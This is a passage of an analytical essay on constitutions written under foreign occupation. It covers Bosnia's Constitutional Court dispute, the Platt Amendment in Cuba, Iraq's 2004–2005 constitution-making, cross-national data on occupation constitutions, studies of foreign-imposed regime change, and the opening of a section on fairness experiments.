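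In its autumn report to the Security Council, summarised by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, Crishock's office blamed most of the continuing obstruction on Republika Srpska's rulers. It also linked the HDZ to problems in the working of the government. The office reported no progress on the five objectives and two conditions that foreign governments set in 2008 for closing it. One objective is to settle who owns the former Yugoslav state's property. Crishock insists that only the central parliament can pass the necessary law, while Republika Srpska claims the property on its territory. The Serb leaders who most want the office closed can therefore help keep it open by refusing to compromise.

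The elections of 4 October 2026 changed only one of the Presidency's three members. 24 Chasa reports that Darijana Filipović won back the Croat seat for the HDZ after eight years, while the Bosniak member, Denis Bećirović, and the Serb member, Željka Cvijanović, began second terms. Cvijanović had campaigned to return powers from the state to the Entities. On taking office she said that imposed decisions had caused disorder over the past four years. In Republika Srpska, Savo Minić, who like Cvijanović belongs to Dodik's party, succeeded Karan as president.

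### The demand that the foreign judges leave

On 2 December the National Assembly of Republika Srpska voted 64 to two to demand that the three foreign judges on the Constitutional Court resign within 30 days. N1's *Republika Srpska Assembly demands resignation of foreign judges from Bosnia's Constitutional Court* reports that the assembly also demanded that the central parliament pass a law letting Bosnian institutions choose the three judges and that, until then, the president of the European Court of Human Rights respect the Serb Presidency member's position on appointments. The assembly asked the Presidency for a written reply and raised the possibility of suspending all or part of Annex 4 on the grounds that it was a treaty others had breached.

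The assembly admitted that it had no power to dismiss the judges (RTV Slon's *NSRS traži ostavke stranih sudija Ustavnog suda BiH*). According to *Isključiti strane sudije iz Ustavnog suda BiH* in the Serbian daily Novosti, the assembly's supporters mainly complain that the foreign judges' votes have decided important cases for years, including those on state property. The constituent-peoples case gives this complaint some basis. But the Serb and Croat judges opposed the Bosniak judges in that case, and the mediators had put foreigners on the court because they expected the local judges to divide along ethnic lines.

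Republika Srpska's National Assembly has also increased the foreign judges' influence on the Constitutional Court by leaving its own seats empty. Elmedin Konaković, Bosnia's foreign minister, said that the assembly had refused for almost three years to appoint the two judges it is entitled to choose (Memić, 2026, *NSRS traži odlazak stranih sudija, burne reakcije domaćih političara*). With both seats vacant, three of seven judges are foreign instead of three of nine, and the other four all come from the Federation.

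Crishock answered the same day, after a meeting of the Steering Board in Sarajevo. He told reporters, according to N1, that the constitution fixes the court's composition and that anyone who wanted to change it should propose a constitutional amendment. The constitution is less strict than that about how the three foreign judges are chosen. Since the first five years ended, it has allowed the central parliament to change the method by ordinary law. Such a law would still need Bosniak and Croat support, and the SDA, the largest Bosniak party for most of the period since the war, wants the foreign judges to stay.

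## Cuba in 1901 and Iraq in 2003–2005

Cuba's first constitution after Spanish rule gave the United States the right to intervene in the country. The United States had insisted on that right partly for its own benefit.

When the United States went to war with Spain in April 1898, Congress adopted an amendment by Senator Henry Teller that disclaimed any intention of ruling Cuba and promised to leave the island to its people once there was peace. American troops stayed after Spain's defeat, and General Leonard Wood became military governor in December 1899.

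Wood began with municipal elections. A man could vote if he could read and write, owned property worth $250 or had served in the Cuban army that fought Spain. Rodríguez Díaz (2008), in *Cuba en el intercambio epistolar de Elihu Root y Leonard Wood*, quotes a letter in which Elihu Root, the American secretary of war, was pleased that these limits shut out the kind of people he blamed for ruining Haiti and Santo Domingo. Even so, of the 31 delegates who met in Havana on 5 November 1900 to write a constitution, Wood thought only about ten were reliable conservatives and called the rest adventurers. The delegates also had orders to settle Cuba's relations with the United States, but the constitution they signed on 21 February 1901 left the subject out.

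### The terms of the Platt Amendment

Root had already sent Wood a list of clauses on 9 February. An editorial in the American Journal of International Law, *The Origin and Purpose of the Platt Amendment* (1914), follows the list from Root's letter to President McKinley and then to Senator Orville Platt, who attached it to an army spending bill. The bill became law on 2 March. It let the president hand over Cuba only when the island had a constitution that included the American terms, either in the text or in an attached ordinance. Three of the eight articles mattered most:

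- Cuba consented to American intervention to keep the island independent and to uphold a government able to protect people's lives, property and freedom.
- Cuba could not take on a public debt unless its ordinary revenue, after current expenses, would cover the interest and gradual repayment. A government that collected $20 million and spent $18 million could borrow only as much as the remaining $2 million would service.
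- Cuba would sell or lease land to the United States for coaling or naval stations.

Unlike Root's list, the final amendment required Cuba to continue the occupation's sanitation work, left the ownership of the Isle of Pines undecided, and required a permanent treaty repeating the terms. The editorial nonetheless calls the two practically identical.

Root was open about the American interest. He wrote that expelling Spain had made the United States the guarantor of order in Cuba "for our own protection", and that Cuba's independence depended on paying its debts and protecting foreigners. He added that, fortunately, what the United States needed for its own interests was what Cubans had been fighting for. That claim was fair for keeping European powers out, which both sides wanted, but much weaker for the naval stations, which the amendment justified partly by America's "own defense". The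 naval stations correspond to the outsider's 3 in the earlier worked example.

The Americans wanted the terms in Cuba's own constitution because of the Teller promise. According to the State Department's *The United States, Cuba, and the Platt Amendment, 1901*, this let McKinley's administration shape Cuban affairs without breaking the promise. The treaty the two governments signed in 1903 meant that Cuba could not escape the terms just by amending its constitution.

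### How the convention gave way

Root's main leverage was the army. On 2 March he wrote to Wood that the delegates could end military government only by finishing all the work they had come to do. Later that month he told Wood to warn them that if they refused the terms, others would do the work instead.

In January, Wood had asked for lower American duties on Cuban sugar, which he thought would help him more than anything else. Root agreed that the United States could hardly demand naval stations and a right to intervene while treating Cuba as its fiercest commercial rival. The State Department's historians report that the American government promised a treaty to give Cuban sugar access to the American market.

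About 5,000 people marched against the amendment in Havana on 3 March. In April the convention sent five delegates to Washington, where they explored limits on intervention, such as a fixed period ending when constitutional government was restored. Root refused to change the text and offered only an official interpretation, that intervention was "not synonymous with intermeddling or interference" in the affairs of the Cuban government.

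On 28 May the delegates accepted the amendment by 15 votes to 14, but with additions of their own. Washington rejected the additions, and Wood gave the convention an ultimatum in early June. On 12 June the delegates accepted the American text by 16 votes to 11. The roll calls in *Acceptance of the Platt Amendment, May and June, 1901* (Hitchman 1971) show that only one delegate, José Ferrer, switched from no to yes between the two votes, and that four opponents missed the second. If all four had voted no, the result would have been 16 to 15. Hitchman notes that the Cuban historian Portell Vilá attributed the May majority to Wood's pressure alone, but Hitchman himself also sees growing support for joining the United States among Cubans who were tired of the deadlock.

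The delegates could have voted no, but the occupation would then have continued. The United States therefore imposed these clauses, in the sense used here, even though Cubans wrote the rest of the constitution. Not every Cuban objected to them. Wood reported that conservatives and business owners feared an American withdrawal would leave them unprotected, so a clause about protecting property suited them. The United States thus took sides in a local dispute by pursuing its own interest. Wood privately wanted more than the amendment provided, and in October 1901 he told President Roosevelt that Cuba would be a valuable acquisition, according to the Theodore Roosevelt Center's summary of the *Letter from Leonard Wood to Theodore Roosevelt* (1901).

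### A reason to provoke intervention

The occupation ended in May 1902. The National Archives' *Platt Amendment (1903)* lists American interventions under the amendment in 1906, 1912, 1917 and 1920. The 1906 intervention followed the disputed re-election of Cuba's first president, Tomás Estrada Palma. His Liberal opponents rebelled that August, and he asked for American help. When American envoys proposed a compromise instead, he resigned and left the country without a government. The United States governed Cuba until 1909.

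Elkins and colleagues take from the legal scholar Paul Carrington the argument that the right to intervene "begot precisely the sorts of disorder it had been intended to prevent". Suppose a party that has lost an election gets a payoff of 3 by accepting the result. If it rebels without foreign involvement, it has a 30 per cent chance of winning power, which is worth 10, and it loses 1 from the fighting. The expected payoff from rebelling is 2, so the party accepts defeat.

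If the United States has the right to intervene whenever life and property are in danger, the rebels no longer have to defeat the government. They only have to burn enough cane fields to bring in the Americans, who will probably hold a new election. If the rebels have an even chance of winning it, rebellion is worth 4 to them, and they rebel. The president may also refuse to make concessions, because he expects the Americans to restore order on his behalf. The two sides cannot both be right about whom the Americans will help, but each may think its chances are good enough to refuse a deal.

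Poverty is another possible explanation for the disorder. In *Cuba Under the Platt Amendment* (1986), the historian Louis Pérez describes veterans of the independence war who came home destitute to an economy that foreigners largely owned. Public office was "the only available hedge against total impoverishment". When a party lost an election, its members lost their livelihoods, which gave them a reason to fight regardless of what the constitution allowed. The occupation had encouraged this dependence on office by giving veterans government jobs in order to break up their armed units. The two explanations are compatible, since poverty made office more valuable and the amendment gave losers another way to reach it. Four interventions in one country are too few to separate the two effects.

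By 1934 Cuban nationalism and wide criticism had made the amendment hard to defend, and Franklin Roosevelt's government agreed to end it. Cuba removed the amendment's terms from its constitution, and a new treaty replaced the old one. The United States gave up the right to intervene, which it had held for thirty-three years. The new treaty kept the acts of the military occupation valid and left in place the lease on Guantánamo Bay, where the United States still has a naval base.

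### What an occupier may change

The conservation principle, which Cohen wants to keep in spirit, comes mainly from two treaty articles. Article 43 of the Hague Regulations requires an occupier to restore public order and safety while respecting the existing laws "unless absolutely prevented". Article 64 of the Fourth Geneva Convention keeps the criminal law in force, except where it threatens the occupier's security or obstructs the Convention. The article also allows the occupier to issue rules essential for carrying out its duties under the Convention, running an orderly government and protecting its own forces.

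An occupier can therefore impose a curfew, or suspend a law that punishes people for their religion. Showing that it needed a new division of power between the capital and the provinces would be much harder. But the treaties do not explicitly ban an occupier from writing a constitution, and some lawyers interpret them more permissively. John Yoo, an American law professor, told a Senate subcommittee in 2003 that the Hague Regulations allow an occupier to transform a country. Cohen calls this a "willful misreading". Other scholars agree with her about what the rules mean but consider them obsolete. Some of these scholars also oppose writing new rules for transformative occupations, because powerful states could use them as legal cover.

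Germany and Japan were the obvious precedents for transforming a country under occupation, but their occupiers could appeal to an older doctrine called *debellatio*, the complete defeat of a state. Under this doctrine, a state ceases to exist when war destroys its government and armed forces and no ally fights on for it. The victor can then act as sovereign, and the limits on occupiers no longer apply because no absent sovereign remains to protect.

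The doctrine suited Germany better than Japan. Germany had no central government after May 1945, and in June the four Allied powers announced they were taking "supreme authority" over it. The jurist Hans Kelsen concluded that the German state no longer existed. But the Allies also said they were not annexing Germany, and West Germany's Constitutional Court later held that the state had survived. Japan had kept its emperor, cabinet and parliament. MacArthur's power there was easier to justify legally by the surrender terms Japan had accepted, as Whitney had done in his memorandum. The Hague rules were still one reason for passing Japan's new constitution as an amendment to the old one.

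*Debellatio* has few defenders today, because the United Nations Charter forbids conquest and a state does not disappear when an invader removes its government. In Iraq the United States and Britain accepted that they were occupying powers. On 22 May 2003 the Security Council, in Resolution 1483, told them to obey the Hague Regulations and the Geneva Conventions. As Cohen points out, it also asked them to help Iraqis reform their institutions, promote human rights and create conditions in which Iraqis could freely determine their political future. Those tasks are hard to carry out while leaving the old regime's laws alone. The resolution gave the Americans grounds for starting a constitutional process, but they could not openly write the constitution if Iraqis were to choose their own future.

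### Who would write Iraq's constitution

Bremer, the head of the occupation authority, at first planned for appointed Iraqis to write a permanent constitution. Voters would approve it in a referendum and then elect a government, and the occupation would end only after that. In July 2003 he appointed a Governing Council of 25 Iraqis to help carry out the plan.

Grand Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, Iraq's most senior Shia cleric, had already rejected the idea. In a ruling in late June, he said that the occupiers had no authority to choose the drafters and that there was no guarantee the text would serve the Iraqi people. He wanted voters to elect the drafters and then approve their work in a referendum.

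There was a respectable argument for appointing the drafters. Benomar (2004), in *Constitution-Making After Conflict*, drew lessons for Iraq from 19 other countries. He warned that the winners of an election for a constituent assembly often dominate it and may be thinking about their own prospects under the system they are designing. An appointed committee may be better informed and can take a longer view, though it will have less legitimacy. He suggested combining an appointed committee with an elected assembly or a referendum. Bremer's plan included a referendum, but Bremer, a foreign official with interests of his own, would have chosen the drafters, directly or through his Council.

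Sistani's principle also suited his community, because Shia Arabs were a majority of the population and an election would probably give them control of the drafting. This does not make his argument wrong, and it had wide popular appeal. In November 2003 Bremer and the Council agreed on a new plan, under which an elected convention would write the permanent constitution in 2005. But local notables would first choose an interim parliament through caucuses, and Sistani objected to those as well. In January 2004 huge crowds demonstrated for direct elections. A United Nations mission then found that Iraq could not hold proper elections before the handover of power planned for 30 June, but could do so by early 2005. The Americans dropped the caucuses. Sistani held no public office, but he had changed who would write the constitution, which was more than the Japanese cabinet ever won from GHQ.

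### The interim constitution

Sistani had less influence over the rules those elected drafters would have to follow. The Governing Council negotiated them privately with American officials in early 2004 and signed them on 8 March as the Transitional Administrative Law, an interim constitution. The law kept Bremer's orders in force until Iraqi legislators changed them. This provision was a milder version of the Platt article that made the acts of Cuba's military government permanent.

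Its most important provision was probably Article 61, on how Iraqis would adopt the permanent constitution. The draft needed a national majority, and would fail if two-thirds of the voters in three or more of the 18 provinces rejected it. Kurdish leaders wanted this veto because Kurds dominated three northern provinces, which had governed themselves since 1991. Several Shia members of the Council refused to sign on 5 March because of the veto, but relented three days later.

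Sistani complained to the United Nations that an unelected council, working under an occupation, was trying to bind an elected parliament. The Security Council did not mention the interim constitution in its next resolution on Iraq, in June 2004, but the veto remained in force. Amending the interim constitution required three-quarters of the new National Assembly and the unanimous consent of a three-member presidency. In the election of January 2005 the main Kurdish list won 75 of the 275 seats, leaving the other members seven votes short of three-quarters. The Kurdish list could therefore block any amendment to remove the veto, whereas the delegates at Philadelphia had been able to ignore the rule for ratifying their work.

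### The summer of 2005

The occupation formally ended on 28 June 2004, although well over 100,000 American troops remained. The interim constitution required the Assembly to finish a draft by 15 August 2005, with a referendum by 15 October and parliamentary elections by 15 December.

The election produced a badly unbalanced group of drafters. Most Sunni Arabs, who had held the leading positions under Saddam Hussein, did not vote because of a boycott, insurgent threats or both. On the advice of United Nations experts, Bremer had approved an electoral law that treated the whole country as one district, so the number of members from an area depended on how many people voted there. If each province had had a fixed number of seats, Sunni provinces would have kept theirs even with a tiny turnout. Only about 17 of the 275 members were Sunni Arabs.

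American officials recognised the problem and pressed the Assembly to add Sunnis to its drafting committee. Fifteen Sunnis, none of whom had a seat in the Assembly, joined in early July, about six weeks before the deadline. Benomar had advised unhurried talks, citing debates that lasted several years in Namibia and two years of open deliberation in South Africa's elected assembly. Iraq's interim constitution allowed an extension of up to six months if the Assembly requested it by 1 August. The committee's chairman considered asking for one, but the Americans urged him to keep to the schedule, and the Assembly did not request an extension.

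The Bush administration wanted to show American voters progress and hoped a political settlement would let it reduce its forces. It also wanted Sunni Arabs to accept the constitution, but the deadline made that harder. In August the Shia and Kurdish party leaders took over the negotiations and often met without the Sunni members. They agreed on strong regional governments, which Kurds already had and some Shia leaders wanted in the oil-producing south. Sunni Arabs lived mostly in provinces with little developed oil and feared that Iraq would break up.

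The American ambassador, Zalmay Khalilzad, joined the leaders' talks, and his embassy supplied proposed wording. Elkins and colleagues cite a Washington Post report of 23 August that American officials had played a "major role", including typing up the draft and translating changes from English into Arabic for Iraqi lawmakers. Typing the draft does not mean that the Americans dictated it, and the finished text gives Islam a role that few American drafters would have chosen. President Bush telephoned the Shia leader Abdul Aziz al-Hakim to ask for concessions to the Sunnis, with little success. The Assembly extended the deadline by a week, but the leaders missed the new deadline too. On 28 August officials read the draft to the Assembly, which did not vote on it. The Sunni negotiators rejected the draft.

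### The referendum by province

The Kurds' veto now gave Sunni Arabs a way to defeat the constitution. On 2 October the Shia and Kurdish majority in the Assembly tried to stop them by reinterpreting the rule. Approving the constitution would take a majority of those who voted, but rejecting it in a province would take two-thirds of all registered voters. A province with turnout below two-thirds could not have rejected the constitution even if everyone who voted had voted no. The United Nations objected, and the Assembly reversed itself three days later.

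Iraqis voted on 15 October. Nationally, about 79 per cent approved the constitution and 21 per cent rejected it. These were the provinces where it did worst:

| Province | Voted no | Enough for a veto? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anbar | 97% | Yes |
| Salahuddin | 82% | Yes |
| Nineveh | 55% | No |
| Diyala | 49% | No |

So the constitution passed because the no vote in Nineveh was about twelve percentage points short of two-thirds. If the interim constitution had set the threshold at half the votes in three provinces, the same ballots would have defeated it. Without a provincial veto, the Shia and Kurdish parties would not have needed to offer the Sunnis anything after August. These outcomes did not depend on who wrote the clauses on oil or Islam. The Americans had more influence over the calendar and the choice of participants than over those clauses, and an early handover and a quick referendum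 were also the results they most needed at home.

The veto produced one late concession. Three days before the vote, Khalilzad helped broker a deal in which the Iraqi Islamic Party, a Sunni group, supported the constitution in return for an early chance to change it. Article 142 required the next parliament to set up a committee that would propose amendments within four months. Voters would decide on them as a package, under the same three-province rule, so the Kurds could block any change they disliked. The committee produced proposals, but parliament never put them to a referendum. Elkins and colleagues wrote in 2008 that the new constitutional structure had not ended Iraq's instability and might have made it worse. The insurgency was already two years old when Iraqis voted, so the constitution cannot have caused it, but two provinces rejected the constitution by more than four to one.

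## Comparisons across many occupations

The constitutions described so far are famous partly because they turned out unusually well or badly, so they are a poor guide to what normally happens. To find out what does, Elkins and colleagues tried in 2008 to list every military occupation of an independent state since 1816 and every constitution that resulted.

### The 42 occupation constitutions

In one study, researchers began with the Correlates of War project's database of armed disputes between states and picked out about 1,600 that might have involved an occupation. After reading about each dispute, they counted 107 occupations in 59 countries. They then compared the dates of these occupations with their own chronology of the world's constitutions, which contains 801 new ones between 1789 and 2005.

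Only 26 of the 107 occupations, about a quarter, led to a new constitution. Some led to several, for a total of 42, roughly one in twenty of all new constitutions. The occupied countries wrote 30 of them during the occupation and 12 within three years of its end. Elkins and colleagues were mildly surprised that so many old constitutions survived an occupation. They could not tell whether the occupiers had deferred to local interests or did not care about local politics.

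Three powers account for 31 of the 42:

| Main occupier | Constitutions | Share of its occupations that led to one | Median years in force by 2005 | Longest-lived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russia or the Soviet Union | 14 | 33% | 5 | Austria 1955 (50 years) |
| United States | 9 | 28% | 3 | Japan 1946 (59 years) |
| France | 8 | 22% | 11.5 | Italy 1947 (58 years) |
| Seven other countries | 11 | 100% for Vietnam, the only one reported | 8 | Paraguay 1870 (70 years) |

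Any average for the whole list therefore depends heavily on what a few great powers did in the countries they chose to occupy. It also gives extra weight to occupations that produced several constitutions. Afghanistan, for example, adopted five in connection with the Soviet occupation.

Besides West Germany and Bosnia, the list leaves out Cuba, presumably because it was a Spanish colony and not an independent state when the Americans arrived. Western Sahara is missing for the same reason, and Northern Cyprus because Turkey controls only part of the island. Elkins and colleagues also warn that they probably missed some occupations after 1997, when their data on disputes end. They added Afghanistan and Iraq by hand.

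Some entries in the list look wrong. Bolivia appears as the occupier of Paraguay in the 1870s, although Brazil and Argentina had defeated Paraguay. The French occupation of Turkey lasts until 1945, but the Turks had expelled all foreign armies by the end of 1923.

The three-year window causes a bigger problem because it includes constitutions written by the occupier's enemies. The list links France's 1946 constitution to Germany, which had lost the war and had no part in the drafting. It links Mexico's 1867 constitution to France, although it belonged to the republicans who had just overthrown the emperor France installed. Elkins and colleagues knew that an occupier might have had no influence on these later texts, and expected that comparing them with the occupier's own constitution would help show whether it had.

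### Do the texts resemble the occupier's?

Elkins and colleagues tested whether occupation constitutions resemble the occupier's own, as they should if outside drafters simply exported their own institutions. They used 92 questions about rights, nearly all with yes-or-no answers. For any two constitutions, they counted the rights found in both, in neither, and in only one, then combined the counts into a single score, the phi coefficient.

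Suppose there are only ten rights to compare:

| | Second constitution includes the right | Second constitution omits it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First constitution includes the right | 4 | 1 |
| First constitution omits it | 1 | 4 |

The numerator of phi is the product of the two kinds of agreement (4 × 4 = 16) minus the product of the two kinds of disagreement (1 × 1 = 1). The denominator is the square root of the product of the four row and column totals (√(5 × 5 × 5 × 5) = 25), so phi is 15/25, or 0.6. Identical constitutions score 1, exact opposites score −1, and a score of 0 means that two constitutions agree no more often than chance would produce.

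Among the 63 constitutions in the sample that were in force in 1946, the Meiji Constitution was the most similar to the new Japanese constitution that replaced it. The American constitution came sixth. Elkins and colleagues conclude that a local tradition persisted "together with a heavy dose of guest-writing". The American constitution ranked 176th of 191 in similarity to Iraq's 2005 constitution, whose closest matches were mostly recent constitutions from Africa, the Middle East and Central Asia.

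The resemblance between Japan's two constitutions is partly a product of the scoring. Elkins and colleagues counted a right as present even if the constitution allowed it only under certain conditions. The Meiji Constitution granted many rights only within the limits of the law, and Kades objected to that same phrase in Matsumoto's draft. A right would score "yes" whether or not parliament could cancel it, so the scores don't reflect one of the main changes the Americans made. They also leave out everything outside the list of rights, including the emperor's powers and the ban on armed forces.

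### A problem with the scores

The ranks may be sound, but the scores behind them are hard to believe. In their own version of the article, Elkins and colleagues report an average phi of −0.35 across all pairs of 565 constitutions. That would mean the typical pair agrees far less often than by chance, which is impossible across so many texts. If one constitution is the exact opposite of a second, and the second of a third, the first and third must be identical. Three texts therefore cannot all be opposites of one another, and their lowest possible average is −0.5. For n texts, the lowest possible average is −1/(n − 1), which is about −0.002 for 565 texts.

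This limit assumes complete data. Some answers may have been missing, but the gaps would have to distort the scores enormously to bring the average down to −0.35. The published article gives the same figure but describes it as the average for constitutions in force at the same time. That description hardly resolves the problem, because the limit is about −0.016 for the 63 constitutions of 1946 taken together and about −0.005 for the 191 of 2005.

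Elkins and colleagues may have used a different formula or shifted the scale without mentioning it. A shift would leave the ranks unchanged. But their claim that occupation constitutions are moderately closer to the occupier's constitution than to others rests on comparing −0.28 with −0.35. Until somebody explains the scores, it is safer to set that comparison aside.

The same three scholars published a shorter companion paper in 2008 with a simpler measure. Elkins, in *Military Occupations and their Constitutional Residue*, takes 112 topics that constitutions have historically covered, from the choice of the executive to the national motto, and calculates the share on which two constitutions match because both cover the topic or both leave it out. In the ten-right example above, the share would be 8 out of 10. The averages are plausible:

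| Constitutions compared | Average agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Two constitutions with no occupation between them | 70% |
| An occupation constitution and the occupier's | 75% |
| An occupation constitution and the country's previous one | 80% |
| Any new constitution and the country's previous one | 81% |

Occupation is therefore associated with agreement on five or six more topics out of 112, a small difference. The occupied countries also kept almost as much of their previous list of topics as other countries do when replacing a constitution. Japan's constitution matches the American one on 73 per cent of topics and the Meiji Constitution on 81 per cent. On this measure, though, the Meiji text is only the eighth closest of 62, so its first place in the other article depends on the method.

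The Soviet Union did not consistently export its constitution either. Poland's 1952 constitution matches the Soviet one on 82 per cent of topics, but Afghanistan's 1987 constitution matches it on only 67 per cent, which is below the average for unconnected countries. The lowest match for any occupier is 58 per cent, between the American constitution and Afghanistan's 2004 constitution.

These percentages measure which topics a constitution covers, not what it provides. A text that makes the emperor sovereign and one that makes him a symbol both cover the head of state. The 75 per cent average comes from only 29 pairs, and the 80 per cent average from 22 occupation constitutions. At least two of the texts that the paper pairs with an occupier's, Germany's of 1919 and Lithuania's of 1938, are not among the 42 in the longer article. The companion paper is good evidence that occupiers rarely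 copied their own constitutions, but much weaker evidence that they had little influence. GHQ in Tokyo, for example, deliberately chose a parliamentary system over the American one.

### How long they last

Elkins and colleagues used a survival model to estimate that occupation constitutions last about thirteen years, against seventeen for all constitutions. This statistical method can account for constitutions that were still in force when the data ended, such as Iraq's, which was one year old in 2005. A simple average would count Iraq's constitution as lasting one year, while a survival model uses only the fact that it lasted at least that long.

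The thirteen-year life expectancy includes time when the occupier was still there to protect the constitution. According to Elkins, it falls to five years if the years of occupation are excluded. Comparing five with seventeen would be unfair, however, because it excludes the protected early years for only one group.

In Elkins and colleagues' own list, between about a quarter and two-fifths of the constitutions that outlasted the occupation were gone within two years, depending on the count, although they write that half are replaced in that time. The list gives 26 constitutions some time in force after the occupier left. Eight of these are listed with two years or less, including Iraq's of 2005, which was still in force. Of the 15 that date from the occupation itself and outlasted it, six were gone within two years.

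On the list, 16 of the 30 constitutions written during an occupation lasted four years or less, but only two of the 12 written afterwards did, and one of those is Iraq's. This fits the argument that rules made under a foreign army have trouble surviving without it. But some of the constitutions written afterwards were by people who had fought the occupier, and some of those written during an occupation were replaced because the occupier wanted a new one. The five texts from the Soviet years in Afghanistan lasted one, five, two, three and two years.

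### What else could explain short lives

Defeat in war may explain why some of these constitutions were short-lived, since Elkins and colleagues estimate that it raises the chance of a new constitution by about 50 per cent whether or not an occupation follows. Some of the countries were also unstable long before they were occupied. The Dominican Republic, whose 1924 constitution lasted three years, has had more than thirty constitutions. A fair test would compare it with a similar country that was not occupied, rather than with the world average.

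Ethnic division is another possible cause. Elkins and colleagues found in related work that constitutions tend not to last as long in ethnically divided countries, and they count Japan's relative homogeneity among the reasons for its success. They also mention oil, which gave Iraqis something valuable to fight over and let each side hope to manage without a constitutional bargain. Japan in 1945 had neither resources nor an army to rely on.

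Long-lived constitutions are equally hard to interpret. The forty-year constitutions of Hungary and Poland raise the average lifespan of occupation constitutions, although Soviet forces were in both countries for nearly all of that time. With only 42 cases, a few long-lived constitutions can change the result. Five had lasted fifty years or more by 2005, and they account for over two-fifths of all the years in the list. One of the five is Austria's entry for 1955, the year the occupation ended, although the constitution Austria uses dates from 1920.

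Elkins and colleagues attribute the survival of some of these constitutions to self-enforcement, but they did not measure it across the 42 cases. Their evidence comes from Japan, where in 1960 the prime minister, Nobusuke Kishi, pushed a revised security treaty with the United States through parliament while the opposition was absent. Thousands of people protested, and Kishi resigned. Elkins and colleagues see this as the public punishing a breach of the constitutional order, as the theory requires. The protesters did not reverse the treaty itself, which survived.

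In 2008, Elkins and colleagues thought that the balance of forces protecting Japan's constitution had collapsed and that an amendment was likely within a few years. They also saw poor prospects for Iraq's constitution. By October 2026, Japan had not amended its constitution, and Iraq's was still in force after 21 years. The Taliban swept aside Afghanistan's constitution in August 2021 while American troops were leaving, as the theory would predict. Only one of the three forecasts was correct, which is a reason for caution about using the theory to predict individual cases.

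### Democracy after foreign-imposed regime change

Undemocratic constitutions can also last for decades, so other researchers have measured democracy instead of longevity. They study military interventions and changes of government, whether or not a new constitution followed.

Bueno de Mesquita and Downs (2006), in *Intervention and Democracy*, assume that leaders want to stay in power. A president who sends troops abroad has to show voters at home some benefit, such as a friendly policy on trade or security. An elected government in the occupied country may be unable to deliver it, because its own voters want something else. A dictator needs the support of far fewer people and can promise cooperation more reliably. Democracies that intervene therefore often prefer a friendly dictator to the risks of an election. If this is right, accountability to voters at home does not make an outside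 power more impartial abroad, and may make it less so.

Monten and Downes (2013), in *Forced to Be Free?*, give more weight to the target country than to the intervener in explaining democratic outcomes. They examined seventy twentieth-century cases in which one government forcibly removed another country's leader but left that country formally sovereign. The accompanying International Security policy brief, *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, reports little democratic improvement on average.

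Some interventions merely replaced a leader, while others also tried to build democratic institutions, for instance by sponsoring elections. Both kinds occurred often enough to cast doubt on Bueno de Mesquita and Downs's argument. Peceny (2014) writes in *Article Review 26* that a variety of democracies did try to set up such institutions.

Peceny reports a strong positive relationship between institution-building by interveners and later democracy across all 6,618 observations in the data. This relationship alone does not show that these efforts worked, because interveners may attempt them mainly in countries that were likely to become democratic anyway.

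Monten and Downes matched each case of intervention with cases that had similar domestic conditions but no intervention, because a comparison with all other countries can overstate the effect. Suppose that four out of ten countries become democratic after a foreign power organises elections, compared with one in ten of all other countries. If the occupied countries were richer than most, and three out of ten equally rich countries became democratic without any intervention, the intervention adds one in ten rather than the three in ten that the first comparison suggests.

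After matching, the relationship was significant only at the 10 per cent level. If institution-building had no effect, chance would still produce a result this strong up to one time in ten, and researchers usually want that figure to be no more than one in twenty. The significance level does not measure the size of the effect, which could be zero, or large but hard to detect in so few cases.

Monten and Downes conclude that sponsoring elections is not enough. Interveners had little success unless the country was economically developed, fairly homogeneous and experienced in representative government. Japan and West Germany were industrial countries that had elected parliaments in the 1920s. Iraq was poorer, more divided and much less experienced in representative government. Allied drafters may therefore have succeeded in 1946–49 largely because of where they were working. Elkins and colleagues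 reach much the same view about Japan, crediting the society more than the "well-intentioned constitutional planner".

Peceny objects mainly to the choice of cases. Monten and Downes left out settlements of civil wars, such as Dayton, because no outside power removed the country's leader. They also left out countries where the United States pressed an allied government to liberalise, as in El Salvador in the 1980s. Peceny thinks both omissions bias the results against finding that intervention can help. Other omissions have the opposite effect. American support for rebels in Angola, for example, does not count as a case because it failed to overthrow the government. He suspects, but is not certain, that the effects of adding all these cases would roughly cancel out.

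Later research examines whether interveners get what they want. Downes and O'Rourke, in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, find that imposing a new regime damages relations between the two countries more often than it improves them. Downes (2023), in *Catastrophic Success*, covers two centuries of such cases and finds that regime change makes civil war and the violent removal of leaders more likely, but does not reduce the likelihood of conflict between the two countries. An outside power can therefore act from self-interest and gain nothing. In the earlier worked example, the outsider would try to get its 3 and leave everyone with less.

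### Clauses that served the occupier

None of these researchers counted what the drafters gained for themselves, and their measures are poor substitutes. Copying is a poor sign of selfishness because a generous outsider might copy its own constitution, thinking it the best available, while a selfish one might keep the old text and add only a clause about a naval base. A constitution can last because it is fair or because an army protects it. A good democracy score does not show that the drafters were disinterested, since a country can become a democracy and still have to give the occupier something valuable.

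Elkins suggests that occupiers may have concentrated on a few provisions they cared about. Haiti's constitution of 1918, written under American occupation, made it easier for foreigners to own land, which would let American investors acquire it for farming ventures. Franklin Roosevelt, then an official at the Navy Department, allegedly claimed to have written the text, but the historian Hans Schmidt gives most of the credit to the State Department's lawyers. For Iraq, Elkins points to the rules for approving treaties, which could make it easier to approve oil agreements with the United States. He does not show that American officials proposed those rules, so the Haitian example is stronger.

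A change to a land clause barely affects the averages. Altering one topic out of 112 moves the agreement score by less than one percentage point. The score may not move at all, since a country that already had a clause on foreign ownership could reverse the clause's meaning and still cover the same topic.

To measure self-interest directly, researchers would have to search all 42 constitutions for clauses on bases, debts, trade, foreign property and the right to intervene, and find out who proposed them. They would have to do the same for clauses that protected local elites, then compare both kinds with what local drafters wrote in similar countries that were not occupied. The comparison would be difficult even with good archives, because a clause that suits the occupier may also suit local people, as Root argued about the Platt Amendment and as many Japanese felt about Article 9.

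## Experiments and natural experiments on rules set by outsiders

Laboratory experiments avoid the main weakness of the cross-national comparisons, because researchers can change who makes a decision and keep everything else the same. Using small sums of money, researchers have tested whether people divide things more fairly when they get no share themselves, and whether a rule works better when the people under it chose it.

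### Dividing other people's money

Konow (2000), in *Fair Shares*, used 360 students at Loyola Marymount University in Los Angeles to test whether people divide money differently when they get a share of it. Students in separate rooms worked in anonymous pairs, folding letters and putting them in envelopes, and each pair's earnings went into a joint account. One of the two workers then divided the account in some sessions, while in others a third student, who had prepared no letters, divided it for a fixed $5.

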